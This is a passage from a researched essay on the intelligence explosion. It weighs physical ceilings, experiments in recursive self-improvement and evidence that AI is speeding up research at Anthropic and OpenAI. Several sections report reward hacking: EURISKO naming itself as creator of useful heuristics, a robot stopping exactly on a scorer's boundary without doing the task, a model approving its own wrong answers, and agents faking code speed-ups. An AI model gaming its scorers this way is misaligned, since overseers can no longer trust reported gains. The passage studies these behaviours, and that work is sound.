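Even if intelligence per unit volume has an upper bound, the total volume can still grow. Hutter distinguishes an inward explosion, which makes a fixed amount of matter compute more efficiently, from an outward explosion, which turns more matter into computers. The inward explosion stops when the matter has become the best possible computer, but the outward one can continue until it runs out of material.

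One reply to *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* suggests that a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory. Data centres don't have the size limits of a human head, which has to be small enough for birth and for a person to carry. A one-gigawatt data centre could power 50 million systems as efficient as the brain, or a million that each used 1 kilowatt, about what Cannell expected from chips of 2021.

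Cannell answered in 2023 that chips take time to make. He pointed out that Nvidia didn't yet produce a million of its best AI chips a year and couldn't quickly increase production tenfold. This is a sensible objection to an overnight takeoff, but it concerns manufacturing capacity, not a physical limit. Epoch AI estimates that by autumn 2025 OpenAI alone had the equivalent of more than a million such chips.

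Volume matters more when a single mind has to be both large and fast. The quickest signals in the brain take about a millisecond to travel ten centimetres. In that time, light in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres. A machine that wide could therefore think at human speed with about the same signal delay as a brain. To think a million times as fast with the same relative delay, it would have to be about 20 centimetres wide. A limit on intelligence per litre therefore constrains one extremely fast, tightly connected mind much more than it constrains a company of AI researchers, who can work separately and send each other their results.

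### How a ceiling affects the speed

Jeff Hawkins, who founded the handheld-computer company Palm and later worked on theories of the brain, has argued that limits on the size and speed of computers rule out a singularity. In his view, self-improving computers would reach the same limits as computers that people improved, only a bit sooner.

He is right that nothing physical can grow to infinity. But a ceiling is no reason to expect AI to reach it only "a bit" sooner, and the debate about takeoff is largely about how much sooner. Reaching the same ceiling in two years instead of two hundred would still be an intelligence explosion.

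A distant ceiling also has little effect on early growth. In the simplest model of growth towards a limit,

growth rate = g × (1 − C/M)

where C is the present level, M is the maximum and g is the growth rate far below the maximum. Suppose software efficiency could rise a millionfold. After ten doublings, it would be about 1,000 times its starting level and growing only 0.1% more slowly than at first. After 17 doublings, growth would be about 13% slower. It wouldn't fall to half its original rate until about the 19th doubling, just before the end.

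Progress could slow long before it reaches the ceiling because of diminishing returns to research. Showing this would require evidence about research, because the existence of a ceiling implies almost nothing about how hard it is to make progress below it.

A nearby ceiling would matter much more. If conventional hardware could become only 10 to 100 times as efficient, as Cannell suggests for the chips of 2021, its efficiency could double between three and seven times. Hardware efficiency alone could then support only a short acceleration, although software could still improve and manufacturers could still build more chips.

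### A best architecture

The ceiling might come from design instead of physics. There may be a best architecture for a learning machine, and it may be fairly simple. Once AI researchers found it, they could still add hardware but would have little left to redesign, so recursive self-improvement would end.

AIXI gives this idea some support, because it is the best possible agent on Hutter's measure and its definition is very short. But AIXI assumes unlimited computing power, and the best design for a real computer may not be so simple. The most direct ways of approximating AIXI need enormous increases in compute for modest gains, and practical systems depend on shortcuts that suit particular kinds of problem.

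A best architecture could also make takeoff faster. If the first roughly human-level AI found it, and the architecture used computing power much better than a brain does, superintelligence could follow in one step. That would look like the takeoff Byrnes expects, with very little recursive self-improvement. If people found the architecture earlier, while AI was still below human level, there might be no software explosion afterwards.

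Human reasoning seems to leave plenty of room for such a step. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000 and a test for it is right 90% of the time. Someone who tests positive has less than a 1% chance of having the disease, but many people, including doctors, assume that the person probably has it. A computer can work out the correct chance almost instantly.

There is little sign that AI research is about to reach a final design. Genewein and colleagues say that gains in algorithmic efficiency come largely from many small changes, with only a few breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer, the network design behind most language models. Those gains should shrink as the field gets close to the best design, but they have continued at about threefold a year or more. Growing compute may explain some of this continued progress.

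AI could still become more capable even if its architecture could no longer be improved. Human technology advanced enormously while the brain changed little, and AI systems with a fixed design could also learn from better data, build better tools and use each other's discoveries.

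## What self-modifying programs have achieved in experiments

Several programs have improved their own code in experiments, and in 2026 a language model improved its own weights. That alone is weak evidence for an intelligence explosion, because a program can get better at its task without getting better at finding improvements. The next gain is then no easier to make than the last. The evidence would be stronger if the improved system were also better than the old one at making the next improvement.

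### How to test for a better improver

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, describe an experiment, called a swap test, that would show whether an improver has itself got better. Researchers give its earlier and later versions the same starting system and budget, let each try to improve that system, and score the two results on tasks that neither version used along the way. The improver has got better if the later version's result scores higher.

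Growing gains from round to round don't prove that the improver is getting better, because the system being improved changes too. In Chen and colleagues' example, two programs both score 0, but any improver would raise the first to 0.1 and the second to 0.8. If the old improver worked on the first program and the new one on the second, the new one would look eight times as good, although the two improvers are equally good. Gains can also shrink while the improver gets better, because the easy improvements have run out.

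Few researchers run the swap test, which compares an earlier and a later improver from the same starting point with equal budgets. Chen and colleagues found 90 studies, published up to mid-October 2026, that described their own systems as recursively self-improving. Twenty-six of these claimed to have produced a better improver, but only four of the 26 made this comparison. Even a clear pass would show only one step of recursion. Evidence of an intelligence explosion would require a series of swap tests in which the improver's advantage kept growing.

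### Two early attempts

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, built EURISKO, one of the first programs that could modify its own methods. His earlier program, AM, explored mathematics using heuristics, or rules of thumb. Lenat's paper *EURISKO* attributes AM's eventual failure to its inability to discover powerful new heuristics, so he designed the new program to modify its heuristics as well as use them.

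EURISKO did best at designing fleets for Traveller, a science-fiction war game. The program simulated battles and adjusted a score for how useful each concept had been. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* gives the example of energy guns, whose score fell from 500 to 100 as EURISKO found how easily armour stopped them. Its fleet won the tournament. The organisers changed the rules a week before the next one, and EURISKO won again, helped by heuristics it had discovered the first time. Its earlier learning had made later improvement easier, at least within one game.

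EURISKO stalled when Lenat moved it to other subjects. According to an encyclopedia entry by Alex_Altair and Dixon-Luinenburg, someone had to enter many new concepts and starting heuristics by hand for every new field. EURISKO could refine what people gave it but couldn't supply that knowledge itself, so human effort limited how fast it progressed.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* describes a more ambitious program that exists mainly as mathematics. The program may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that looks for rewrites, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The proof starts from axioms about the program's hardware, initial code and goal. It must also show that searching longer for a different rewrite wouldn't be better, so the program can't adopt a change that blocks a larger one.

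But hardly any useful change can be proved useful in advance. Suppose a coding program could keep a longer record of its past mistakes. Nobody can prove that this would help with next year's tasks, so recent systems try such changes on a set of tasks and count the successes. They can make far more changes this way than a Gödel machine could, but some of those changes will be mistakes.

### Propose, run, score, keep

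The recent systems share a simple loop:

1. A language model proposes a change.
2. The system runs the changed version on some tasks.
3. A scorer, usually another program, grades the results.
4. The system keeps the change if the score is good enough and discards it otherwise.

They differ mostly in what the loop can reach:

| System | What it could change | What stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | Programs that solve a problem chosen by a person | The language models, the search procedure and the scorer |
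| Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | The code of a coding agent, which also edits that code | The language model, the scorer and the rules for choosing which agent to modify |
| AIDE² (2026) | The harness of a research agent | Both language models, the agent proposing the changes, the budget and the scorer |
| Self-edited weights (2026) | Most of the weights of a language model | The tools, the practice problems and the version doing the editing |

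AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, needs a person to set up each problem. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), that person supplies instructions, a first program and an evaluator that scores new ones. Language models then repeatedly modify the better programs. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling, circuit design and matrix-multiplication routines among AlphaEvolve's uses. The process produces a better program for one problem but doesn't change AlphaEvolve itself.

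AlphaEvolve is still part of an indirect feedback loop, because it runs on Google's Gemini models and has worked on the code that trains them. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that one faster routine had cut Gemini's training time by 1%. That saving is worth a lot of money to Google, but it is weak feedback. If every cycle saved another 1%, halving the training time would take 69 cycles.

The Darwin Gödel Machine modifies itself more directly. It starts with a coding agent, made of a language model and a harness, and has the agent edit its own harness. Modifying a coding agent is itself a coding task, so the hope is that an agent that gets better at coding will also get better at improving itself. The system keeps an archive of past agents from which new ones can branch, so the search doesn't depend on a single line of descent. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) reports that the success rate on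 SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, rose from 20% to 50%. One run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000.

Agents that are better at coding are not always better at improving themselves. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that an agent's benchmark score can be a poor guide to how well its descendants do. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang et al. (2026) therefore choose which agents to modify based on their descendants' success. Their method beat earlier ones with less processor time, and its gains carried over to other programming tasks and other language models.

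The Darwin Gödel Machine paper also compared the system with a version whose improver couldn't change, and the self-modifying version did better. This suggests that letting the improver change helped over the whole run. But the comparison doesn't show which improver would do better with the same agent, because the two runs soon had different agents to improve. *Hyperagents* (2026), a follow-up, also lets the system rewrite the procedure that proposes changes. But it moved the evolved improver to a new task together with the agent it had been improving, so the improver's own contribution remains unclear.

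### AIDE² and its fixed improver

AIDE², from the company Weco AI, comes closer to AI research. It rewrites the harness of an agent that tries to improve a piece of code, such as a machine-learning program, against a numerical target. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran it for eight days without human help. It proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven. Every version had the same budget for each task, so no rewrite could score higher by using a larger budget. The agent's score on hidden data rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years.

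Seven kept rewrites sound like steady progress, but the count is weak evidence. Chen and colleagues calculate that a loop scoring 99 useless changes, each with some random error, would still accept 4.2 of them on average, because a lucky score sometimes beats the previous best. Weco's three complete runs accepted seven, two and four, an average of 4.3. (Rewrites that crashed got no score, so the figure for pure luck should be slightly lower.)

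Results on four outside benchmarks are much better evidence, because these benchmarks had no influence on which rewrites were chosen. The final agent matched or beat the human-engineered one on all four, including a weather-forecasting problem unlike anything it was selected on, so the gain was real and transferred to new tasks. Most of the gain may have come in the first half of the run, since the agent from step 47 did better than the final agent on two of the four.

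Some of the gain came from cutting waste. The starting agent put its full history into every prompt, while the final one used short summaries, which made its prompts between 7 and about 50 times shorter on the outside benchmarks. Shorter prompts leave more of a fixed budget for trying ideas, but a system can make a saving like that only once.

AIDE² is also less recursive than it sounds, because the agent doing the rewriting stayed fixed. In the eight-day run, Weco's human-engineered agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, rewrote agents that ran on a cheaper model, Gemini 3 Flash. The rewritten agents never took over the rewriting.

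Srikanth and colleagues then ran a version of the swap test. They put the agent from step 47 in charge of the rewriting and compared it with the human-engineered agent in the same role. Both began with the same agent to improve, and each had three runs of 50 steps. Their average final scores were 0.780 and 0.782. The self-improved agent got close to its final score in about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the human-engineered agent, but the researchers call the result inconclusive because each had only three runs.

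Matching two years of human engineering is more impressive than it sounds. But the test doesn't measure whether the step-47 agent is better at making improvements than the simple agent it developed from, which is the most important comparison for recursive self-improvement.

### A model that edits its own weights

All three systems leave the language model's weights unchanged. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave a freely available model with 27 billion weights the tools to change them. The model saw its graded answers to practice maths problems and could write code to read and edit its weights. It could also run itself up to 20 times per session to compare the edited version with the original. The software blocked ordinary training, so the model had to work out by reasoning which weights to change.

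Its best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The session took a few hours on one graphics chip. The edit added 0.5 to a single setting in every layer of a certain type, and fewer answers then ran past the length limit. On one problem, the original model had repeated the same sentence 549 times without answering. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from stopping before the limit, with little change in mathematical ability.

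A similar experiment at MIT supports the same conclusion. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), an article from an automated newsroom, reports that GPT-6 Astra edited the weights of a small model and raised its score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%. The edit stopped the small model from repeating itself endlessly. Astra couldn't improve another small model that rarely repeated itself.

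The gains in Fan and colleagues' experiment did not add up over its eight consecutive sessions, although they write that accuracy "only rises." Every session began from the original weights, so each new edit replaced the previous one. The model withdrew its edits in five sessions and submitted one in each of the other three. The submitted edits happened to come in increasing order of size, which three edits would do by chance one time in six. The original model also did all the editing, so the experiment didn't test whether an improved model would be a better editor.

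The smaller models in the same family failed. The 2-billion-weight model made no edit. Those with 4 and 9 billion added random noise to their weights and broke themselves. The 4-billion model withdrew its edits, but the 9-billion model submitted one that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

Even the 27-billion-parameter model had trouble identifying which of its changes were useful. In a second experiment, it had to repair a copy of itself that the researchers had damaged so badly that it solved no problems. It found the faulty block of weights and brought accuracy back to 33%, compared with 58.5% for an undamaged model. Its change to that block alone would have brought accuracy to 55%, but it also altered 19 undamaged blocks, which lowered the result to 33%.

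### The scorer as a limit

A loop of this kind can improve only what its scorer measures, and it can't distinguish a real improvement from a change that only raises the score. EURISKO already had this problem. One of its heuristics inserted its own name as the creator of other useful heuristics, which made the program use it more often.

Chen and colleagues describe a recent robotics system that kept a change to the robot's skills only after the change passed several checks, including trials in new scenes and a separate task. Changes continued to pass, but in 123 rounds the robot never succeeded at the task it was meant to learn. The scorer used a spherical boundary to judge whether the robot had reached its target, and the system learned to stop exactly on the sphere's surface. People also had to repair the harness about twice for every change the system kept.

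Adding a second judge doesn't necessarily help. In another experiment that Chen and colleagues cite, a model trained using its own judgements until it approved 94% of its answers, up from 72%, but the share of its answers that were correct stayed at 20%. Judges built on other companies' models accepted many of the same wrong answers.

Self-improvement doesn't always make a system worse in this respect. Srikanth and colleagues tested AIDE² on 38 cases where an agent could make a piece of code look fast in isolation without making the whole program faster. The starting agent did this in 55% of the cases and the final agent in 32%, although nothing in the loop had rewarded the change. The final agent also repaired a broken scoring script that it might have been able to exploit.

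The need for a scorer also limits which subjects these loops can work on. In *MetaRSI / RSI2*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) counted 55 self-improvement loops across 22 subjects. All but two relied on a program's tests, a known answer, a simulation or the reproduction of a published result. The number of loops more than doubled in August 2026, but every new one used tests, known answers or simulations. Economics, history and philosophy still had no loops. AI research suits these loops only in part, because code is much easier to check than the choice of what to research.

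Measuring an agent's ability to improve AI takes an especially large amount of computation. AIDE² needed one round of grading to measure an agent as a researcher. To measure an agent as an *improver*, Weco ran three searches of 50 steps, which is about 150 rounds of grading, and the result was still too uncertain to use. At the speed of the eight-day run, 150 rounds take 12 days, so testing 99 candidates one after another would take more than three years. More chips would shorten the wait but wouldn't reduce the total computation. This is probably why most systems select for performance on tasks, and their designers hope that the ability to improve comes with it.

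### Whether any system has accelerated

In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey from late September 2026, Wu, Xu and colleagues conclude that AI systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing more of them. They find that the evidence does not yet establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

A few experiments have run swap tests, which check whether an updated improver works better than the original. Tan and colleagues gave each improver a copy of the same system and an equal budget. The original raised the system's score by 4.9 points and the updated one by 7.2. This is the clearest sign of real recursion in these experiments, though it is a single self-reported comparison. STOP, an older program that improves programs that improve programs, passed the test when it ran on GPT-4 but not on two weaker models.

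Chen and colleagues also describe a system for reading electrocardiograms that improved less with each round. It gained 13.07 points on outside benchmarks in the first round, 3.01 in the second and 0.38 in the third. Its improver may have kept getting better, but not fast enough to offset the greater difficulty of the remaining improvements.

Results published since the survey don't overturn its conclusion. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese overview of the field, describes a November system called ELITE that raised a coding agent's score from 60.0% to 85.6% without grading every candidate on full tasks. It finished in about a ninth of the time the Darwin Gödel Machine needed. Reducing the grading could make self-improvement much cheaper, since checking changes took 75–94% of the cost in a study the overview cites. But ELITE still changes only the harness, and its speed doesn't show that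 each round of improvement makes the next one faster.

The most direct attempt to build each change to a model's weights on the last came from the group behind the 27-billion-weight experiment. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of the same size that did household tasks in a text simulation and edited its weights between working sessions, each time starting from the weights the last session had left. In four attempts it kept one edit, which raised the share of tasks it completed from 41.6% to 45.2%. It kept no edits from the later sessions.

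These failures to accelerate are weaker evidence against an explosion than they look, because the ability to self-improve seems to depend strongly on how strong the model is. STOP worked with GPT-4 but not with weaker models, and a model with 27 billion weights was strong enough where one with 9 billion was not. A loop has to run its model thousands of times, so researchers outside the large companies mostly use small or cheap models. They also leave the main training process alone, while the companies that train the strongest models can let those models work on it too.

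## How much AI is speeding up AI research inside the laboratories

The companies that train the strongest models use them every day to build the next ones, and until recently outsiders had to rely on the companies' own claims about how much this helps. From August to October 2026, staff from METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic. They published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

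METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and said it wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's work on the estimate took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic staff and saw test scores for unreleased models and records of training compute, headcount and spending on AI agents. Anthropic turned down a few of METR's requests. It didn't pay METR, but it let METR use its models for free for the work. During this period, Anthropic offered a job to one member of the METR team, who declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the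 member's work.

In return for giving METR access, Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic cut most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that revealing what drives the speed-up would hurt the company commercially and show others how to go faster. He may well be right, but the cuts leave the public relying on METR's judgement much more than METR thinks ideal.

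### The evidence from test scores

The main evidence left in the public version comes from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the benchmark-based Epoch Capabilities Index. METR plotted Anthropic's models' scores against time and found that the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, puts the recent trend on METR's graph at about 29 points a year. Dividing by 1.9 gives about 15 points a year for the earlier trend. A doubled pace therefore means gaining twice as many points a year, which doesn't make a model twice as capable. After one year at the faster pace, Anthropic was about 14 points, or eleven months, ahead of its old trend.

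The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers the uncertainty in fitting lines to the scores, but METR also had to decide which models and benchmarks to include and which statistical method to use. Other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

Including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, a figure Anthropic had published with one of its Haiku models, to about 1.9. Anthropic finished training three of these models between July and October, and METR knew them only as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Including them also makes it harder to believe that Claude Mythos was a single large jump and that nothing else had changed, an argument that Zvi Mowshowitz points out someone could make from the public models alone.

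These models may add less independent evidence than they seem to. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models, and dprkay thinks they are versions of the same underlying systems. They score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher than the public models, which is about three weeks of progress at the recent pace.

In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez says the strongest objection she has seen comes from Toby Ord. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and larger runs usually bring a one-off gain. After allowing for this gain, Ord finds that the scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. When dprkay fitted a line with both a jump at Mythos and a change of slope, the slope after the jump was 1.63 times the earlier one. The larger training run could therefore explain a good part of the apparent acceleration, but probably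 not all of it.

METR also got 1.4 when it included models from every developer. It gave two possible explanations for the lower figure:

- Anthropic's earlier models may have scored too low, which would make its later improvement look faster than it was.
- Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, so the scores understate how good its models are.

Zvi adds that Anthropic used to trail OpenAI on Epoch's original index and has now caught up, so some of the change may come from that and from a shift in Anthropic's focus. A company can catch up without help from AI by adopting methods that already work elsewhere. However, Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and was convinced by it.

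The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the test scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic let it publish. METR says the unpublished evidence made it take the twofold estimate more seriously, but outsiders can't check how much weight that evidence deserves. The public evidence alone supports a speed-up of roughly 1.4 to 1.9 times.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

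METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the present increase in Anthropic's pace, perhaps about 80% of the increase, not 80% of all its progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would have added 0.8, and without it the pace would still be about 1.2. If Ord's figure of 1.4 is right, the same 80% would mean that AI has added only about a third to the old pace.

METR reached the guess partly by elimination. Anthropic uses more training compute every year, but METR is confident that this growth has not sped up, so it can't explain why progress has. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but they don't explain as well why it continued for a year.

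Progress seems to have sped up around October 2025, about when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours at a time, which is also consistent with AI speeding up research. Researchers told METR that AI had changed how they look for ideas. One said that promising directions had come up because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks".

But the timing also fits other explanations. METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and that AI's share has grown since. Anthropic interviewed the people who had made the advances behind the first Mythos model, and attributed the gains it could identify to human research. Reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error, had also become a rich source of improvements by then. The case for AI as the main cause is therefore much stronger for autumn 2026 than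 for the year as a whole. Most of METR's reasons for the 80% are in the part that Anthropic removed.

AI speeds up AI research mainly by helping people. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, although researchers described "signs of life" that suggest this could come soon.

METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, data, training compute and experiment compute, and found no evidence of any that would prevent further progress within twelve months. Its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more information, so it isn't confident that it has found them all.

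That finding is some evidence against the strictest versions of the argument that a shortage of chips for experiments will hold back research. In the production function from Whitfill and Wu's paper, if the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 0.5 and the two have equal weights, adding labour to a fixed stock of chips can never more than double research output. If extra AI labour has already raised overall progress by two-thirds or more, research on algorithms has probably sped up by more than that, which puts it close to that limit or past it. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also thinks the speed-up rules out the strictest views of the compute bottleneck. He thinks compute could still become a serious constraint somewhat later, which he always considered more plausible.

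### Why twelvefold productivity is not twelvefold progress

In informal Slack polls and interviews, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express.

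Both numbers could be right, because a researcher's productivity is only one of the things that determine how fast the models improve. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from a doubling of progress to the productivity it would take. (Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment.)

1. Models improve through better algorithms and through more training compute. Since compute isn't growing any faster than before, better algorithms have to supply the whole acceleration. If they supplied between half and two-thirds of past progress, they must now improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, because AI may not have caused all of the speed-up.
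2. Researchers need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, making algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Researchers then need more help every month just to keep going at the new pace, which brings Cotra's estimate to about 10 times.

The first two steps also work in the other direction. The table is based on the assumptions that labour and experiment compute matter equally, that half of past progress came from algorithms, and that ideas haven't become harder to find.

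| Gain in researchers' productivity | Speed of algorithmic progress | Speed of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 6 times | 2.4 times | 1.7 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

Cotra finds her estimate of 10 surprisingly close to the staff's 12, but the match depends on the weights given to labour and compute. To make algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast, researchers would need to become 3.7 times as productive if labour had 70% of the weight and compute 30%, but 21 times as productive if the weights were reversed.

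It is also unclear what people mean when they say they are 12 times as productive. Cotra imagines a researcher who lives through ten days for every day that passes outside, and so reads, talks and thinks faster as well as coding faster. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* applied the same standard to an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. By that standard, a fourfold gain means that AI helps Anthropic as much as if every technical employee did four hours' work in each hour without AI. Redwood Research thought this very unlikely to be true at the time.

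People who answer a Slack poll may only be thinking of how long a task would have taken by hand, and may count tasks they would never have done without AI. In a May survey by METR (2026), participants reported a median threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4-fold to twofold gain in the value of their work. The same month, METR (2026) judged that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, the framing was a problem, and people are bad at answering such questions.

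Counting code doesn't rely on anyone's opinion, but it can overstate how much research has sped up. Anthropic reported that contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, points out that coding is only part of the job, so this can't mean eight times as much research. He still concludes that coding agents alone made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. His conclusion holds only if the code is as good as before and no more verbose, and some of his METR colleagues disagree with him.

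The self-reports are better evidence that the speedup is growing than of how large it is. If people exaggerate by about the same amount each time, a doubling of the reported speedup in a few months still means that the tools got much more useful. METR's survey found a slower rise, with participants estimating that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. This may be partly because most people outside Anthropic don't have access to its best internal models.

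### Anthropic's changing position

Anthropic has its own reason to measure the acceleration, because its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for managing dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for research that AI has dramatically sped up. According to Cotra, Anthropic crosses the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. By that point, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely.

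In August, Anthropic said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the document was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that an overall speedup of more than 2 "seems plausible". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

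"Less than 2" accurately describes 1.97, but most readers would picture a much lower number. METR complained that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

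Anthropic then raised its estimate quickly. In September, when it released Claude Opus 5.5, it put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. Early in November it told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's assessment came out on 5 November, and five days later Anthropic amended its filing to say that it had met the threshold.

In its filing, Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The day before, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two positions are compatible because the policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration. So the filing isn't independent confirmation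 of METR's number.

McCandlish had said on the day of METR's report that many of its conclusions matched his own. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the speed of progress "in the coming weeks", including its position on the threshold and new safety and security measures. The filing answered the question about the threshold before that analysis was published. Anthropic said only that it was evaluating the implications.

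By Anthropic's measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from almost none earlier in the year. "Led" means Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. No task Anthropic measured ran entirely without people.

The writer Benjamin Todd extrapolates from this trend that Claude will lead most of the research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year. But going from leading a task under supervision to needing no supervision is a different kind of change, and may not follow the same curve. The share of research that AI leads also doesn't measure how much faster the research gets done. If Claude led a quarter of the work and did it instantly, and people did the rest at the same speed as before, research overall would go only a third faster.

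### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI published its own report on 18 November. The news site Infobae gives the estimated share of research and development tasks that its agents completed successfully, grouped by how long the work would take a person:

| Length of task for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents also did much better at some kinds of work than others. They completed 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching runs, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run models.

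OpenAI warned that some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks its researchers delegate. If researchers learn what agents are good at and stop giving them anything else, the success rate rises even if the agents stay the same. The success rate could also understate the improvement, since people who trust the agents more may give them harder tasks of the same length.

The amount of agent work grew faster than the success rate. In October, the average researcher had agents doing the equivalent of 5.7 human workdays every calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, each researcher's agent use would have cost $2,400 a day, up 62% in a month. These figures measure how much work the agents were given, not the quality of the results. Researchers complained of "AI slop" that they had to check closely before using it in larger experiments.

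OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind two of its models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas and said AI had helped implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the same day as the report, some of them described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said that the main idea was their own but had started to work well only after Codex suggested a change. The researchers who worked on later training stages and on safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models.

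This evidence relies on a small number of people recalling who thought of what, and credit for an idea that came out of a conversation is hard to divide. It still matters more than another rise in the amount of code, because AI has been slowest to take over the part of research that involves choosing what to try. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long, while others thought the agents still lacked research taste.

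In answer to one hypothetical question, the researchers said they would give up 40% of their human colleagues to keep the current agents. If that was the most they would give up, 60% of the staff with agents was worth as much to them as the full staff without. The agents were therefore worth about as much as multiplying the staff by 1.7, which is far below 12 times. The two companies asked different questions about different models, but the comparison shows how much the answer depends on the wording.

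OpenAI also rates the danger from its models' ability to improve AI. It determined that GPT-6.2 Astra meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement, according to system card passages quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Astra is the first model at that level that OpenAI has released publicly, and GPT-6.2 Sol, released alongside it, is below the threshold.

OpenAI tested the model on five kinds of work:

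- finding out why past OpenAI experiments had failed
- writing faster code for one of OpenAI's chips
- reducing the time it takes to train a small language model
- improving an already trained model within a fixed budget
- building models for machine-learning competitions

Zvi saw a huge jump in the test of training a small model but didn't think the five tests alone gave a very good picture. OpenAI's own capability index had too few points for him to tell whether the new model was on or above the previous trend. OpenAI therefore has evidence that its models are better at research tasks, but nothing as direct as METR's comparison to show how much this speeds up their improvement.

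### Whether benchmarks overstate the gain

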